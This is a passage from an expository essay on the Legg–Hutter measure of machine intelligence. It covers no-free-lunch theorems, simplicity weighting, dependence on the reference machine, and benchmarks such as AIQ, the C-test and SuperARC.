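Both answers rebut the charge of impossibility, but Legg and Hutter's needs more than unequal weights, since some unequal weights still produce a tie. Simplicity weights avoid a tie by Igel and Toussaint's test, because on any reference machine a long enough run of 0s followed by an equally long run of 1s is far simpler than almost any rearrangement of the same digits.

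But we could bring the agents' scores arbitrarily close together by designing a reference machine on which each of the 64 two-button environments has a seven-bit program and every other environment has a very long one. Each press would give a reward of 0 or 1/2, to stay within Legg and Hutter's cap. The 64 environments would then have half of the total weight available, and every agent would get the same total reward from them. Agents could differ only in the other environments, whose combined weight we could make as small as we liked. Hibbard considered building a similar machine but noted that several of his state machines can behave identically and would count only once. That difficulty doesn't arise here because the 64 environments all behave differently.

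### What the reply concedes

If all agents tie under equal weights, any difference between their scores must come from unequal weights. In the three-bit example, the agent that repeats the last bit scores 1.83, a third of a point above the average of 1.5. Compared with equal weighting, 000 and 111 each gain 1/8 in weight, which adds 5/8 of a point to its score, and the other strings each lose 1/24, which subtracts 7/24, for a net gain of exactly 1/3. This lead is evidence that the agent suits constant strings, but it is evidence of intelligence only if there is a good reason to care more about constant strings.

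Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) prove a similar result about searching for a target in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*. They define an algorithm's bias toward a target as how much better it does than random picking, and show that its biases toward all possible targets of a given size add up to zero. They also prove a limit on how many targets an algorithm can favor. For example, if the target is one item in a thousand and the algorithm's clues don't depend on which item it is, the algorithm can beat random picking by ten percentage points per try for at most 1% of the possible targets.

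A designer who accepts all this still has to decide how much to assume, which Pfister and Jud describe as a dilemma. The more regularities an algorithm assumes, the more efficient it can be in worlds that have them, but the greater the risk that the actual world doesn't. Anyone designing a measure of intelligence faces the same choice, because the measure's weights determine which assumptions it rewards. Legg and Hutter chose to favor simplicity, and the no-free-lunch theorems can't show whether that is a good choice.

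### Every computable learner fails somewhere

Another kind of no-free-lunch result doesn't involve averages, so changing the weights doesn't affect it. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, distinguishes theorems that hold only relative to some weighting from "absolute" ones that need none. He studies learners that see an infinite sequence of bits one at a time and try to predict the next one. A learner succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, it predicts every bit correctly.

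The basic argument comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any learner that a computer can run, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the learner predicts from the bits before it. The learner gets every bit wrong, yet the sequence is computable, because a program can run the learner and reverse its predictions. For the agent that repeats the last bit, the sequence is 101010…, and for the one that predicts the opposite of the last bit, it is 111111…. Both are about as simple as a sequence can be, so other learners would easily learn to predict them.

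Putnam also showed that we can always improve on the defeated learner. A new learner can predict the sequence that defeated the old one for as long as the data match it, and copy the old learner as soon as they don't. It succeeds on every sequence the old one did, and on this one too. But another sequence defeats the new learner in the same way, so there is no best learner.

Belot goes further and shows that failures are, in a precise sense, far more common than successes. If any sequence of bits is allowed, a learner succeeds on a countable set of sequences (one that could be written out as a list) and fails on an uncountable set. Successes are still rare under a more lenient standard, which allows mistakes to continue as long as their frequency falls to zero. Belot explains what "rare" means here with a game in which two players take turns adding a block of bits to a sequence, one wanting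 the learner to succeed and the other wanting it to fail. The second player can always win by adding, on each turn, a block that contradicts the learner's predictions and is long enough to make it wrong at least half of the time so far. When both the learner and the sequence have to be computable, successes and failures are equally numerous, but Belot proves that successes are still rare in a version of this sense adapted to computation.

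Legg and Hutter's reply to Edmonds doesn't help here, because Belot's result holds for computable sequences and doesn't weight them. The result rules out a computable agent that can learn every computable pattern, but it doesn't make agents tie, so it isn't an objection to measuring intelligence. Simplicity weights can at least make the failures count for little, since the sequence built to defeat a complicated learner may have hardly any weight. A very simple learner may still fail in an environment with a large weight, because the program for the sequence that defeats it needs to be only slightly longer than its own.

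### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 the theorems came up in a public argument between two prominent AI researchers. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialized. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. He said people don't notice their limits because "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine" (quoted in Sullivan, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*).

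LeCun had quantified this idea in an earlier interview. In his example, the visual system receives a million signals, each on or off, and has to decide whether they show a particular pattern. With three signals there would be eight combinations, and 2⁸ = 256 ways of sorting them into "yes" and "no". With a million signals there are about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ combinations, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that power. If 10¹⁶ bits were enough to describe a brain completely, it could compute at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ of these ways of sorting, a negligible share.

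The arithmetic is right, but it gives every function equal weight, as the no-free-lunch theorems do. Nearly all of these functions are patternless lists of answers that no computer small enough to fit in the universe could store. By this standard nothing is general, so the argument can't show that people are narrow compared with anything else. LeCun's chess example is better evidence, because the rules of chess are simple and an inexpensive program can beat the world champion.

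Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reports that he accepted the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in what it learns. But he said a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models come close to this. He also found it more remarkable that people had invented chess.

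Hassabis's claim about learning is too strong if taken literally. A universal computer can run any program that someone gives it, but Belot's result shows that no computable learner can work out every computable pattern from data, even with unlimited time and memory. The claim is more plausible if learning includes being taught the rule, which is how most people learn chess.

LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny confusing "general" with "universal" and argue that humans are neither. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, its limited time, memory and attention restrict it to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

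The disagreement is partly about vocabulary. LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that he has no doubt machines will one day match humans in every domain, and that he objects to the word "general". Both he and Hassabis said at Davos in January that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). In July, Alexandre Lebrun, who runs LeCun's new company AMI Labs, opposed using the term "AGI" at all (蕃新聞, *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作*, 2026). Hassabis still uses the term, and The Decoder reports that he thinks AGI is possible within five years.

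Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible". They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, and add that a system with finite energy would have almost none to spend on each of infinitely many tasks. Neither objection works against the Legg–Hutter measure. The theorem doesn't apply to its weights, and because of those weights, nearly all of the score comes from a finite number of environments. The energy argument also depends on every task needing its own share of effort, but a single skill, such as keeping a tally, can help with many tasks. In any case, the measure would still be usable even if no system could reach the maximum score.

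Instead of AGI, they propose aiming for systems that can learn to outperform humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps in human abilities. The word "important" gives some tasks weight and others none, which excludes the patternless problems that dominate LeCun's count.

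## Weighting environments by simplicity

If agents' scores can differ only because some tasks count for more than others, a measure of intelligence needs a good reason for its weights. Legg and Hutter base their weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They argue that intelligent agents follow this principle, so a measure of intelligence should reward agents for following it.

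### The argument from Occam's razor

Many hypotheses about an agent's environment will usually fit everything it has observed, so it needs some other way to choose between them. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a typical intelligence-test question: what comes next in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people say 10, because the *k*th number seems to be 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its fifth number is 58.

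This formula is 2k plus 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4). The added part is zero for the first four numbers, and we can make the fifth number anything we like by changing the 2 in front of it. The first four numbers therefore give us no reason to prefer 10 over any other answer. Test-writers still mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter take this as evidence that people consider it intelligent to prefer simple hypotheses.

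In their second example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note, and a player who says no loses it. After trying both answers a few times, an intelligent player will settle on yes. But the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the 13th note. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might happen to say no to that note and survive.

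Legg and Hutter think "yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. They conclude that a measure should reward using Occam's razor on average, even though it sometimes leads to disaster.

Weights of 2^(−K) can do this. The program for the deadly game needs an exception for round 13, so it is longer than the program for the ordinary game and has less weight. If we count only the money, a player who always says yes wins $200 in the ordinary game and $120 in the deadly one. A player who says no only in round 13 wins $190 in both. Always saying yes thus wins $10 more in the ordinary game and $70 less in the deadly one, so it is the better policy if the ordinary game has more than seven times the weight. An exception that adds three bits is enough, because it gives the ordinary game 2³ = 8 times the weight.

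The argument assumes that preferring simple hypotheses is intelligent in general, and the number sequence is weak evidence for that. People who write such questions usually start from a short rule, so 10 would be the most likely answer even if simplicity were not a useful guide elsewhere. Hibbard's 2015 book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives a better reason. Scientific laws govern the world, and a program that describes many observations can be shorter if it captures what they have in common. An agent that searches for short programs is therefore searching for laws.

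This supports using Occam's razor in worlds like ours, but it doesn't show that simpler environments deserve extra weight among all computable ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* supports linking intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the measure. Someone who shares that doubt could base the weights on the real world instead.

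### Complexity and difficulty

The psychologist Linda Gottfredson describes general intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity, which might suggest giving complex environments more weight. Legg and Hutter reply that a complex environment can be easy. They imagine one that takes a long program to describe because its actions and observations are related in many ways. It always gives the maximum reward, so even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score.

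They call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. Occam's razor concerns the complexity of hypotheses, and a hypothesis models the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect the reward. So if the aim is to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the weights should depend on the complexity of environments rather than their difficulty.

An environment's complexity does limit its difficulty, though. If we ignore computing time, a near-perfect solution never needs to be much longer than the environment's own program, because an agent could contain a copy of that program and use it to search for the actions that earn the most reward. Simple environments therefore can't be very difficult in Legg and Hutter's sense, although complex ones can be easy. Since a very difficult environment must be complex, its individual weight is small.

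A simple environment may still require an enormous amount of computation from the agent. A short program can give the agent the product of two large primes and reward it for finding them. Another short program can solve this by trying every possible divisor in turn, but with large enough primes this would take longer than the age of the universe. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper on how much computation it takes to reach a goal, points out that Legg and Hutter's weights ignore the agent's computation. Some computable substitutes for K do take running time into account.

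### Questions and answers

Hibbard objects that Occam's razor applies to answers, whereas environments are questions. When an agent looks for a program that explains its observations, the program is an answer, and shorter answers are better. But the programs in Legg and Hutter's sum are the problems the agent has to solve. Hibbard says longer programs pose harder problems, so they arguably deserve more weight.

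The environment that always gives full reward shows that longer programs don't always pose more difficult problems. But only long programs can pose problems that are difficult in Legg and Hutter's sense, so a weaker form of the objection still holds: weighting environments by simplicity gives most of the weight to easy problems, and that choice needs a justification.

One of the two counterarguments Hibbard himself gives is that the weights on an infinite list of environments have to approach zero eventually. This is true, but they don't have to fall from the start. A designer could give the most weight to environments of about 1,000 bits and let the weights fall after that. In Hibbard's finite model, more complex environments can have more weight than simpler ones.

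His other counterargument is that short programs are more likely to turn up in a series of coin tosses, and we may want to weight environments by how likely they are to occur. This is closer to Legg and Hutter's reasoning. AIXI scores highest when its starting probabilities match the examiner's weights, so an examiner who wants to reward agents for expecting simplicity has to give simple environments more weight, even if that makes the exam easier. Giving complex environments more weight would reward agents for expecting complexity. The disagreement is about whether a measure of intelligence should reward good expectations or success at difficult problems.

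### How steeply the weights fall

An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) times the weight of one with a complexity of 100 bits. Raising the score by a thousandth of the maximum in the simpler environment is worth as much as going from zero to the maximum in more than a trillion trillion of the more complex ones. Hibbard adds that early rewards may have more weight than later ones. A few lucky choices at the start of a simple environment can then count for more than good choices in a very difficult one.

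Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, complains that the measure is biased toward agents that do well in simple environments. He writes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but those at or below 100 almost completely determine an agent's score.

Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, because only finitely many programs are that short or shorter. Whether the simpler environments almost completely determine the score depends on the reference machine, because each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight but can also nearly double the number of environments.

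Suppose every program starts with a header that gives the length of the rest of the program, and every program defines a different environment. With a standard header, the Elias gamma code, programs longer than 100 bits have about 1.3% of the total weight. With a more compact one, the Elias delta code, they have about 14%. Alexander's claim is fair in the first case, but in the second, the environments defined by these longer programs could easily determine which of two similar agents ranks higher.

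### The invariance theorem

A universal machine can run programs written for any other machine if it first reads a translator. If the translator from machine U to machine U′ takes 500 bits, no string can be more than 500 bits more complex on U′ than on U. A translator in the other direction limits the difference the other way. So for any two machines there is a constant *c*, the same for every string *x*, such that

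|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c

The invariance theorem makes the choice of machine almost irrelevant for very complex strings. For a string of a trillion coin tosses, a 500-bit change in measured complexity makes no practical difference.

The constant does limited harm in prediction too. As Leike and Hutter explain, if a predictor starts with simplicity weights, the number of mistakes it makes on a computable sequence *x* is at most some multiple of K(x), however long the sequence continues. Changing the machine can add only a fixed number of mistakes, because the initial weights gradually stop mattering as the predictor learns from the data.

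Legg and Hutter's measure never updates the examiner's weights in response to data. Changing the machine can also multiply or divide an environment's weight by up to 2^c, where c is the length in bits of the translator between machines. For a 500-bit translator, that is about 10¹⁵⁰. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives a limit of 4^c for weights rescaled to add up to 1. It finds that changing the machine preserves the form of a predictor's average-case guarantee, but notes that the guarantee's constants may be large.

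Changing the length of each task's description by one bit can reverse a ranking. Suppose that agent A again scores 0.9 at chess and 0.2 at mazes, that agent B scores 0.6 at both, and that these are the only two tasks. If chess takes 11 bits to specify on one reference machine and mazes take 10, chess has a third of the weight and B wins, 0.60 to 0.43. If chess takes 10 bits on another machine and mazes take 11, chess has two thirds of the weight and A wins, 0.67 to 0.60. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents.

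### Hibbard's biased machine

Hibbard shows that a suitable machine can make almost the whole score depend on any one environment we like. To favor chess, for example, we can start with an ordinary machine U₀ and build a new one that follows three rules:

- If the program is a single 1, run chess.
- If the program starts with between one and ten 0s followed by a 1, run forever without producing anything.
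- If the program starts with eleven 0s, ignore them and run the rest on U₀.

Chess now has a one-bit program, so its weight is 1/2. The programs for all other environments start with eleven 0s, so their combined weight is at most 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. An agent's score is therefore half its chess result plus at most 0.0005, and we can shrink that margin by requiring more 0s.

Deep Blue's chess added only about 10⁻³⁰¹ to its score in the earlier example. On this machine it would add close to 0.5, which is nearly the maximum. Yet the machine is universal and satisfies the invariance theorem, since it can run any program for U₀ with eleven extra bits.

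### Heaven, hell and AIXI

Hibbard's machine at least rewards skill at something, but Leike and Hutter show that the score can depend almost entirely on one arbitrary choice. They scale down any acceptable set of weights, give the freed weight to a single environment, and prove that the resulting set is still acceptable.

In the added environment, the agent's first action determines all its future rewards. Suppose going left leads to heaven, where the agent gets the maximum reward forever, and going right leads to hell, where it gets nothing forever. This environment gets a weight of 0.999, and all environments share the remaining 0.001 in their original proportions.

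Suppose a brilliant agent that would have scored 0.8 under the original weights happens to go right first, and a dull one that would have scored 0.3 happens to go left.

| | Heaven-or-hell environment (weight 0.999) | Score under the original weights (weight 0.001) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant agent, goes right | 0 | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| Dull agent, goes left | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9993 |

The brilliant agent had to choose before it had any evidence about which way led to heaven, so its intelligence was no use. Leike and Hutter consider only agents that don't choose at random, and none of these can score between 0.001 and 0.999.

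The same method works against AIXI if we put hell behind whichever action it takes first. AIXI then scores as close to zero as we like, while some other agent scores close to 1. AIXI's guarantee of the top score doesn't apply because AIXI and the examiner use different machines.

We can also change AIXI's weights and keep the examiner's fixed. Leike and Hutter pick a policy and construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows it, but sends the agent to hell if it ever deviates. They call weights that strongly favor this environment "dogmatic". While AIXI follows the policy, the environment looks exactly like a normal one, so no observation can weaken AIXI's expectation that deviating leads to hell.

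Suppose AIXI gives this environment a probability of 99%, and no agent can earn a reward of more than 1. Disobeying then has an expected reward of at most 0.01, so AIXI will obey whenever it expects obedience to earn more than that. If we pick a policy that scores close to the minimum on the examiner's measure, AIXI will score close to the minimum too.

If the examiner uses the dogmatic weights instead, the chosen policy scores close to the maximum any agent can reach. This works for any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing. In that case the maximum may be low, since doing nothing may not earn much.

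Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Their proofs show that bad machines exist. A defender of the measure can reply that nobody would choose one, but then needs a principle that excludes them.

### Searching for a natural machine

Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for example by counting its internal states and symbols. In his 2015 book, Hibbard mentions choosing the machine with the fewest states. But the number of states alone isn't an adequate measure of simplicity, because Claude Shannon showed in 1956 that a universal machine needs only two states if it has enough symbols. Counting both requires deciding how many symbols a state is worth, which is another choice about how to measure simplicity.

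Legg and Hutter also expect that switching between simple machines would have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents, because these agents can cope with many environments. This is plausible for environments that give agents time to learn, but it fails when an early mistake is irreversible, as in the heaven-or-hell environment, which is very easy to describe.

Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. This excludes Hibbard's chess machine if the limit is shorter than the rules of chess. It works less well against Leike and Hutter's examples. They estimate that a dogmatic machine under which the agent ignores hell only when the expected reward is below 0.001 can run the standard machine's programs with ten extra bits. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the standard machine and the favored policy,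 which can be very short, such as "always do nothing".

A limit strict enough to exclude such machines would exclude nearly everything except the standard machine. Leike and Hutter point out the more basic problem that somebody still has to choose the standard. If it were Hibbard's chess machine, the rule would accept other machines that favor chess and might reject ordinary ones.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to avoid choosing a standard machine. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. In his example, a string of a million random bits has no short program on the nice machine. The bad machine prints that string when given the program 0, and if a program starts with 1, it runs the rest as the nice machine would. The bad machine can therefore imitate the nice one by adding one bit to each program, but the nice machine needs about a million bits to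 imitate the bad one.

To turn this into a measure, he imagines feeding random bits to a machine. Some bits make it behave like another machine from then on, as a 1 does with the bad machine. As we keep adding bits, we move from machine to machine. With only these two machines, we would spend almost all our time at the nice one, since we leave the bad one half the time and almost never return. If the share of time spent at each machine also settled when we included all universal machines, those shares would measure how natural each one is.

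Müller proves that the shares don't settle down. He constructs an infinite series of machines, each leading to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so a walk that enters the series may never come back. He compares these machines to a computer virus because each imitates many slightly modified copies of itself.

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. If we change every machine to swap the 0s and 1s in its output, the changed machines imitate each other exactly as the originals did, so we can't use imitation to decide which set is natural. Müller finds some smaller collections of machines in which the shares settle down, but relabeling the outputs always gives another collection that works just as well.

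The same problem arises when we describe a physical system such as a gas. One person might list the particles' positions first and another their velocities, and neither order is the correct one. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

His argument is convincing for methods that use only the relations between machines. One could still choose a machine by some outside standard, such as how well its short programs match the real world, but the measure would then depend on that standard as well as on the theory of computation.

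### Replies since 2020

Leike and Hutter had asked what properties a good reference machine should have. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) propose one such property, symmetry between rewards and punishments. They allow rewards between −1 and 1, where negative rewards are punishments, and require each environment to be exactly as complex as its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments are swapped. They build such a machine by making every program on an ordinary one start with a keyword that indicates whether to make that swap. An agent that ignores its rewards then scores exactly 0, because it loses in the mirror image whatever it gains in the original environment.

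This solves the heaven-or-hell problem. An agent that goes left gains 1 in the original environment and loses 1 in its mirror image, which has the same weight, so its first move no longer affects its combined reward from the two. But symmetry doesn't prevent other kinds of bias. The method works on any machine, and it would turn Hibbard's chess machine into one that gives a quarter of the weight to chess and a quarter to chess with the rewards reversed. If these environments consisted of many games, an agent could learn from the first game whether winning is rewarded, and its skill at chess would again determine most of its score.

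Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, clarify what choosing a machine involves. They prove that, under weak conditions, any weighted average of an agent's performance across environments equals its performance in one combined environment, up to a constant factor. The combined environment in effect draws one of the others at random and then behaves like it throughout.

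Alexander showed in 2019 that no single deterministic environment is a good measure of intelligence, because an agent that blindly repeats a successful agent's actions does equally well. The combined environment avoids this problem because it is random, but choosing a reference machine still amounts to choosing one environment in which to test every agent.

More recent papers have narrowed the choice of machine without settling it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) argues that if some class of machines is especially suitable for learning from data, it can't be one that allows arbitrary weights. *From Grind to Grasp* discusses work by Peter Sunehag and Hutter on building better machines, where "better" means that the most useful programs are short. It notes that they also had to start from a reference machine.

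Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the reference machine could be considered a feature, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, we could choose a machine on which chess is easy to program. This is a sensible way to build specialised measures, but it gives up an aim of the original proposal. Legg and Hutter left a discount factor out of their formula because they wanted "a single definition of machine intelligence", without an adjustable parameter, but the reference machine is itself an adjustable parameter.

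People could also agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends this for the theory of prediction. Everyone would adopt the same "Schelling point" machine, one that people can all settle on because it stands out, and use short interpreters to write programs in whatever language they like. The paper argues that the exact choice of machine would then matter little, because the constants in its theorems would be small.

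Small constants are good enough for those theorems, but they can still reverse a ranking of agents. Agreeing on a reference machine would make scores comparable, as agreeing on the metre does for lengths. But switching from metres to feet doesn't change which of two people is taller, while switching reference machines can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

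## Tests built from simplicity-weighted tasks

A test designer has to choose one reference machine and replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure a computer can calculate. Researchers first did this with letter puzzles, nine years before *Universal Intelligence* appeared.

### Letter sequences: the C-test

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published the C-test in 1998. Test-takers continue sequences of letters. An easy sequence is a, d, g, j, which continues with m because each letter is three places after the last. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g because it alternates between two sequences. The first (a, z, y, x) goes backward one letter at a time, wrapping around from a to z, and the second (a, c, e, g) goes forward two at a time.

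The C-test grades each sequence with a variant of Levin's Kt, which adds the length of a program in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. A 12-bit program that takes 256 steps scores 20, because 256 is 2⁸. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, because once a search has found one program that prints the sequence, it can abandon any other program whose score is already higher. Even so, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* notes that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running over two trillion programs.

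Hernández-Orallo also gave the test to people. They did worse on sequences with higher grades, so the grades roughly matched what people find hard, even though they were calculated without reference to any human population. The participants' scores also correlated with their results on a conventional IQ test.

However, a program can do well at such puzzles without being good at much else. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes one that exploits the few formats most IQ questions come in, such as filling in a missing letter or number. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) infer in *Comparing humans and AI agents* that simple programs could do well on the C-test too. The C-test also leaves out exploration, because nothing the test-taker does affects what it sees next.

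### Random programs as environments: Algorithmic IQ

Legg and Joel Veness built a test in which the agent acts. Their Algorithmic IQ, or AIQ, estimates the Legg–Hutter measure by sampling. They generate random bits until they have a complete program, use that program as an environment, and repeat. Short programs come up more often, in line with the measure's simplicity weights, so the agent's rewards can be averaged without further weighting.

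The programs are written in BF, a language with eight one-character commands, such as "move right along the tape" and "add one". Legg and Veness added a ninth that writes a random symbol. In each round, the agent's recent actions go onto an input tape and the program runs. The first symbol of its output becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next becomes the observation. Legg and Veness discard programs that exceed 1,000 steps in a round, which removes about 10%. The first bit of each program determines whether all its rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero. Alexander and Hutter later proposed the same method to make the measure symmetric.

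Legg and Veness compared six agents:

- Random acts at random.
- Freq tracks the average reward for each action and ignores observations.
- Q(0) is a basic form of Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action after each observation.
- Q(λ) also gives credit for a reward to earlier actions.
- HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI with a limited model of its environment and a sample of simulated futures.

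Legg and Veness ran each agent except the slow MC-AIXI in 10,000 environments. With 100,000 rounds per environment, Random scored zero and the other agents' scores rose in the order of the list, as they had expected. With fewer rounds, every learning agent's score fell, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learns slowly. The others kept their order. The order also stayed the same when they changed the number of symbols on the tape, the size of the observations, the order of reward and observation, and the computing limit. Giving MC-AIXI more simulated futures steadily raised its score, while giving it a longer memory seemed to stop helping fairly early.

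Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiments in 2018. The simpler learning agents performed much as before, but MC-AIXI's scores differed from the originals. Unlike Legg and Veness, he also found that the number of available actions affected the results.

This is decent evidence that a simplicity-weighted test can rank learning programs sensibly. It isn't evidence about very different systems, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tried only one reference machine. They also searched for each agent's best settings on the test itself, so each score partly measures how well an agent's designers can tune it.

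Most of the environments are small. Nearly 40% of the sampled programs have ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found that those with fewer than five don't produce anything very interesting. By 30 symbols, they found many environments incomprehensible. A sample of 10,000 would almost never include chess or anything else that takes hundreds of symbols to specify.

### People against Q-learning

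In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed a test for people, animals and machines. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any point and still get an estimate. The test adapts task difficulty to the agent. It favors environments in which random behavior has an expected score of zero and no sequence of actions can trap the agent in permanent reward or punishment. The second condition excludes the heaven-or-hell environment that Leike and Hutter used against the Legg–Hutter measure.

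A year later, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a simplified version, without the adaptive part, to 20 people from a university department and to a Q-learning program. The agent moves among a few connected cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, each move in a fixed, repeating pattern and leave rewards and punishments in the cells they visit. The agent sees all the cells but has to work out which character is which, and ideally where Good will go next. People saw colored squares and neutral symbols, with arrows for rewards.

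Each test had seven environments of three to nine cells, and each environment lasted 20 to 80 moves, for a total of 350. On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259. Both did worse in more complex environments. The correlation between score and complexity was −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

The difference between the averages isn't statistically significant, but this alone doesn't show that people and Q-learning performed equally well. The test statistic that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval for the gap ranging from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. Although the experiment was small, this interval is narrow enough to make a large human advantage on these tasks unlikely.

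Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the test isn't general enough, though one could instead conclude that a short program that updates a table is as intelligent as a university researcher. One of their reasons is that they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent. That alone would amount to rejecting a test because its result was unwelcome, but they also identify specific faults. Good and Evil never react to the agent, and what a person learns in one environment may be no use in the next. They had also chosen Q-learning's settings from 400 combinations, after trying each in 1,000 practice sessions.

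Most importantly, they suspect the simplicity weighting, which makes very simple patterns likely and, they think, makes rich interaction impossible even in highly complex environments. They would give more probability to environments that reward accumulated knowledge and social ability. Legg and Veness blame the particular environments, whose simple random patterns suit algorithms, and point out that the test differs greatly from the Legg–Hutter measure. This is a fair defense of the measure, but Legg and Veness didn't test any people on AIQ, so their results don't show that people would do better on a more faithful version.

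### Why compression is a related test

Agents in these environments do well by predicting what comes next, and predicting data well amounts to compressing it. A method called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor, and better predictors produce smaller files. Storing a symbol takes about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave it beforehand. A symbol takes one bit if its predicted probability was 1/2, three bits if it was 1/8, and only about 0.04 bits if it was 0.97.

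*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a list of 74 numbers that takes up 592 bits. The standard compression program gzip can't shorten it. A language model's predictions reduce it to 416 bits, and a program that generates the list takes 320 bits. The program is shorter because it encodes rules directly. For example, a 24-bit instruction to count up from 110 in steps of 3 replaces about 20 numbers.

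The shortest possible compressed length of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity. The ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction, weights hypotheses by simplicity as AIXI does but takes no actions. A compression test therefore covers only the predictive half of the Legg–Hutter measure. If an agent predicts exactly which button gives a reward but never presses it, the test can't detect that failure.

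### Language models and short programs

Yoran and colleagues gave language models sequences of numbers and asked for the shortest program that would print each one. Some sequences came from real audio, text and human DNA. Others came from randomly generated programs in a small language the team designed, with shorter programs more likely.

On the generated sequences, GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024, wrote a correct program 44.7% of the time. Three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 did so 8.5%, 18.0% and 33.3% of the time, from smallest to largest. A small model that Yoran and colleagues trained on a million examples from the same generator reached 92.5%. But on real data, that model's success rate was 0.1% or less, while GPT-4o's ranged from 36% to 84%.

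Like Deep Blue, the trained model gets excellent results on one family of tasks and almost none elsewhere. GPT-4o's results on real data also overstate its ability. Yoran and colleagues inspected a sample of correct programs from GPT-4o and the largest Llama. More than 95% of the programs for real data just repeated the sequence without finding any pattern in it, compared with only 20% of those for generated sequences.

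In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) tried to penalize such copying. They asked models for formulas that reproduce 100 short binary sequences. A correct formula gets full credit, multiplied by a factor for how well it compresses the sequence. A formula that only lists the positions of the 1s gets a tenth of the credit, and one that copies out the sequence gets a hundredth.

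| Model | Genuine formula | List of positions | Copy | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

ChatGPT-4.5 ranked first among the language models, although it found no genuine formulas. Claude 3.5, which found a few, came fourth. Fifteen of the 28 models got every sequence wrong, including some of the newest (Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2). Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this as a decline in basic reasoning ability from one version to the next.

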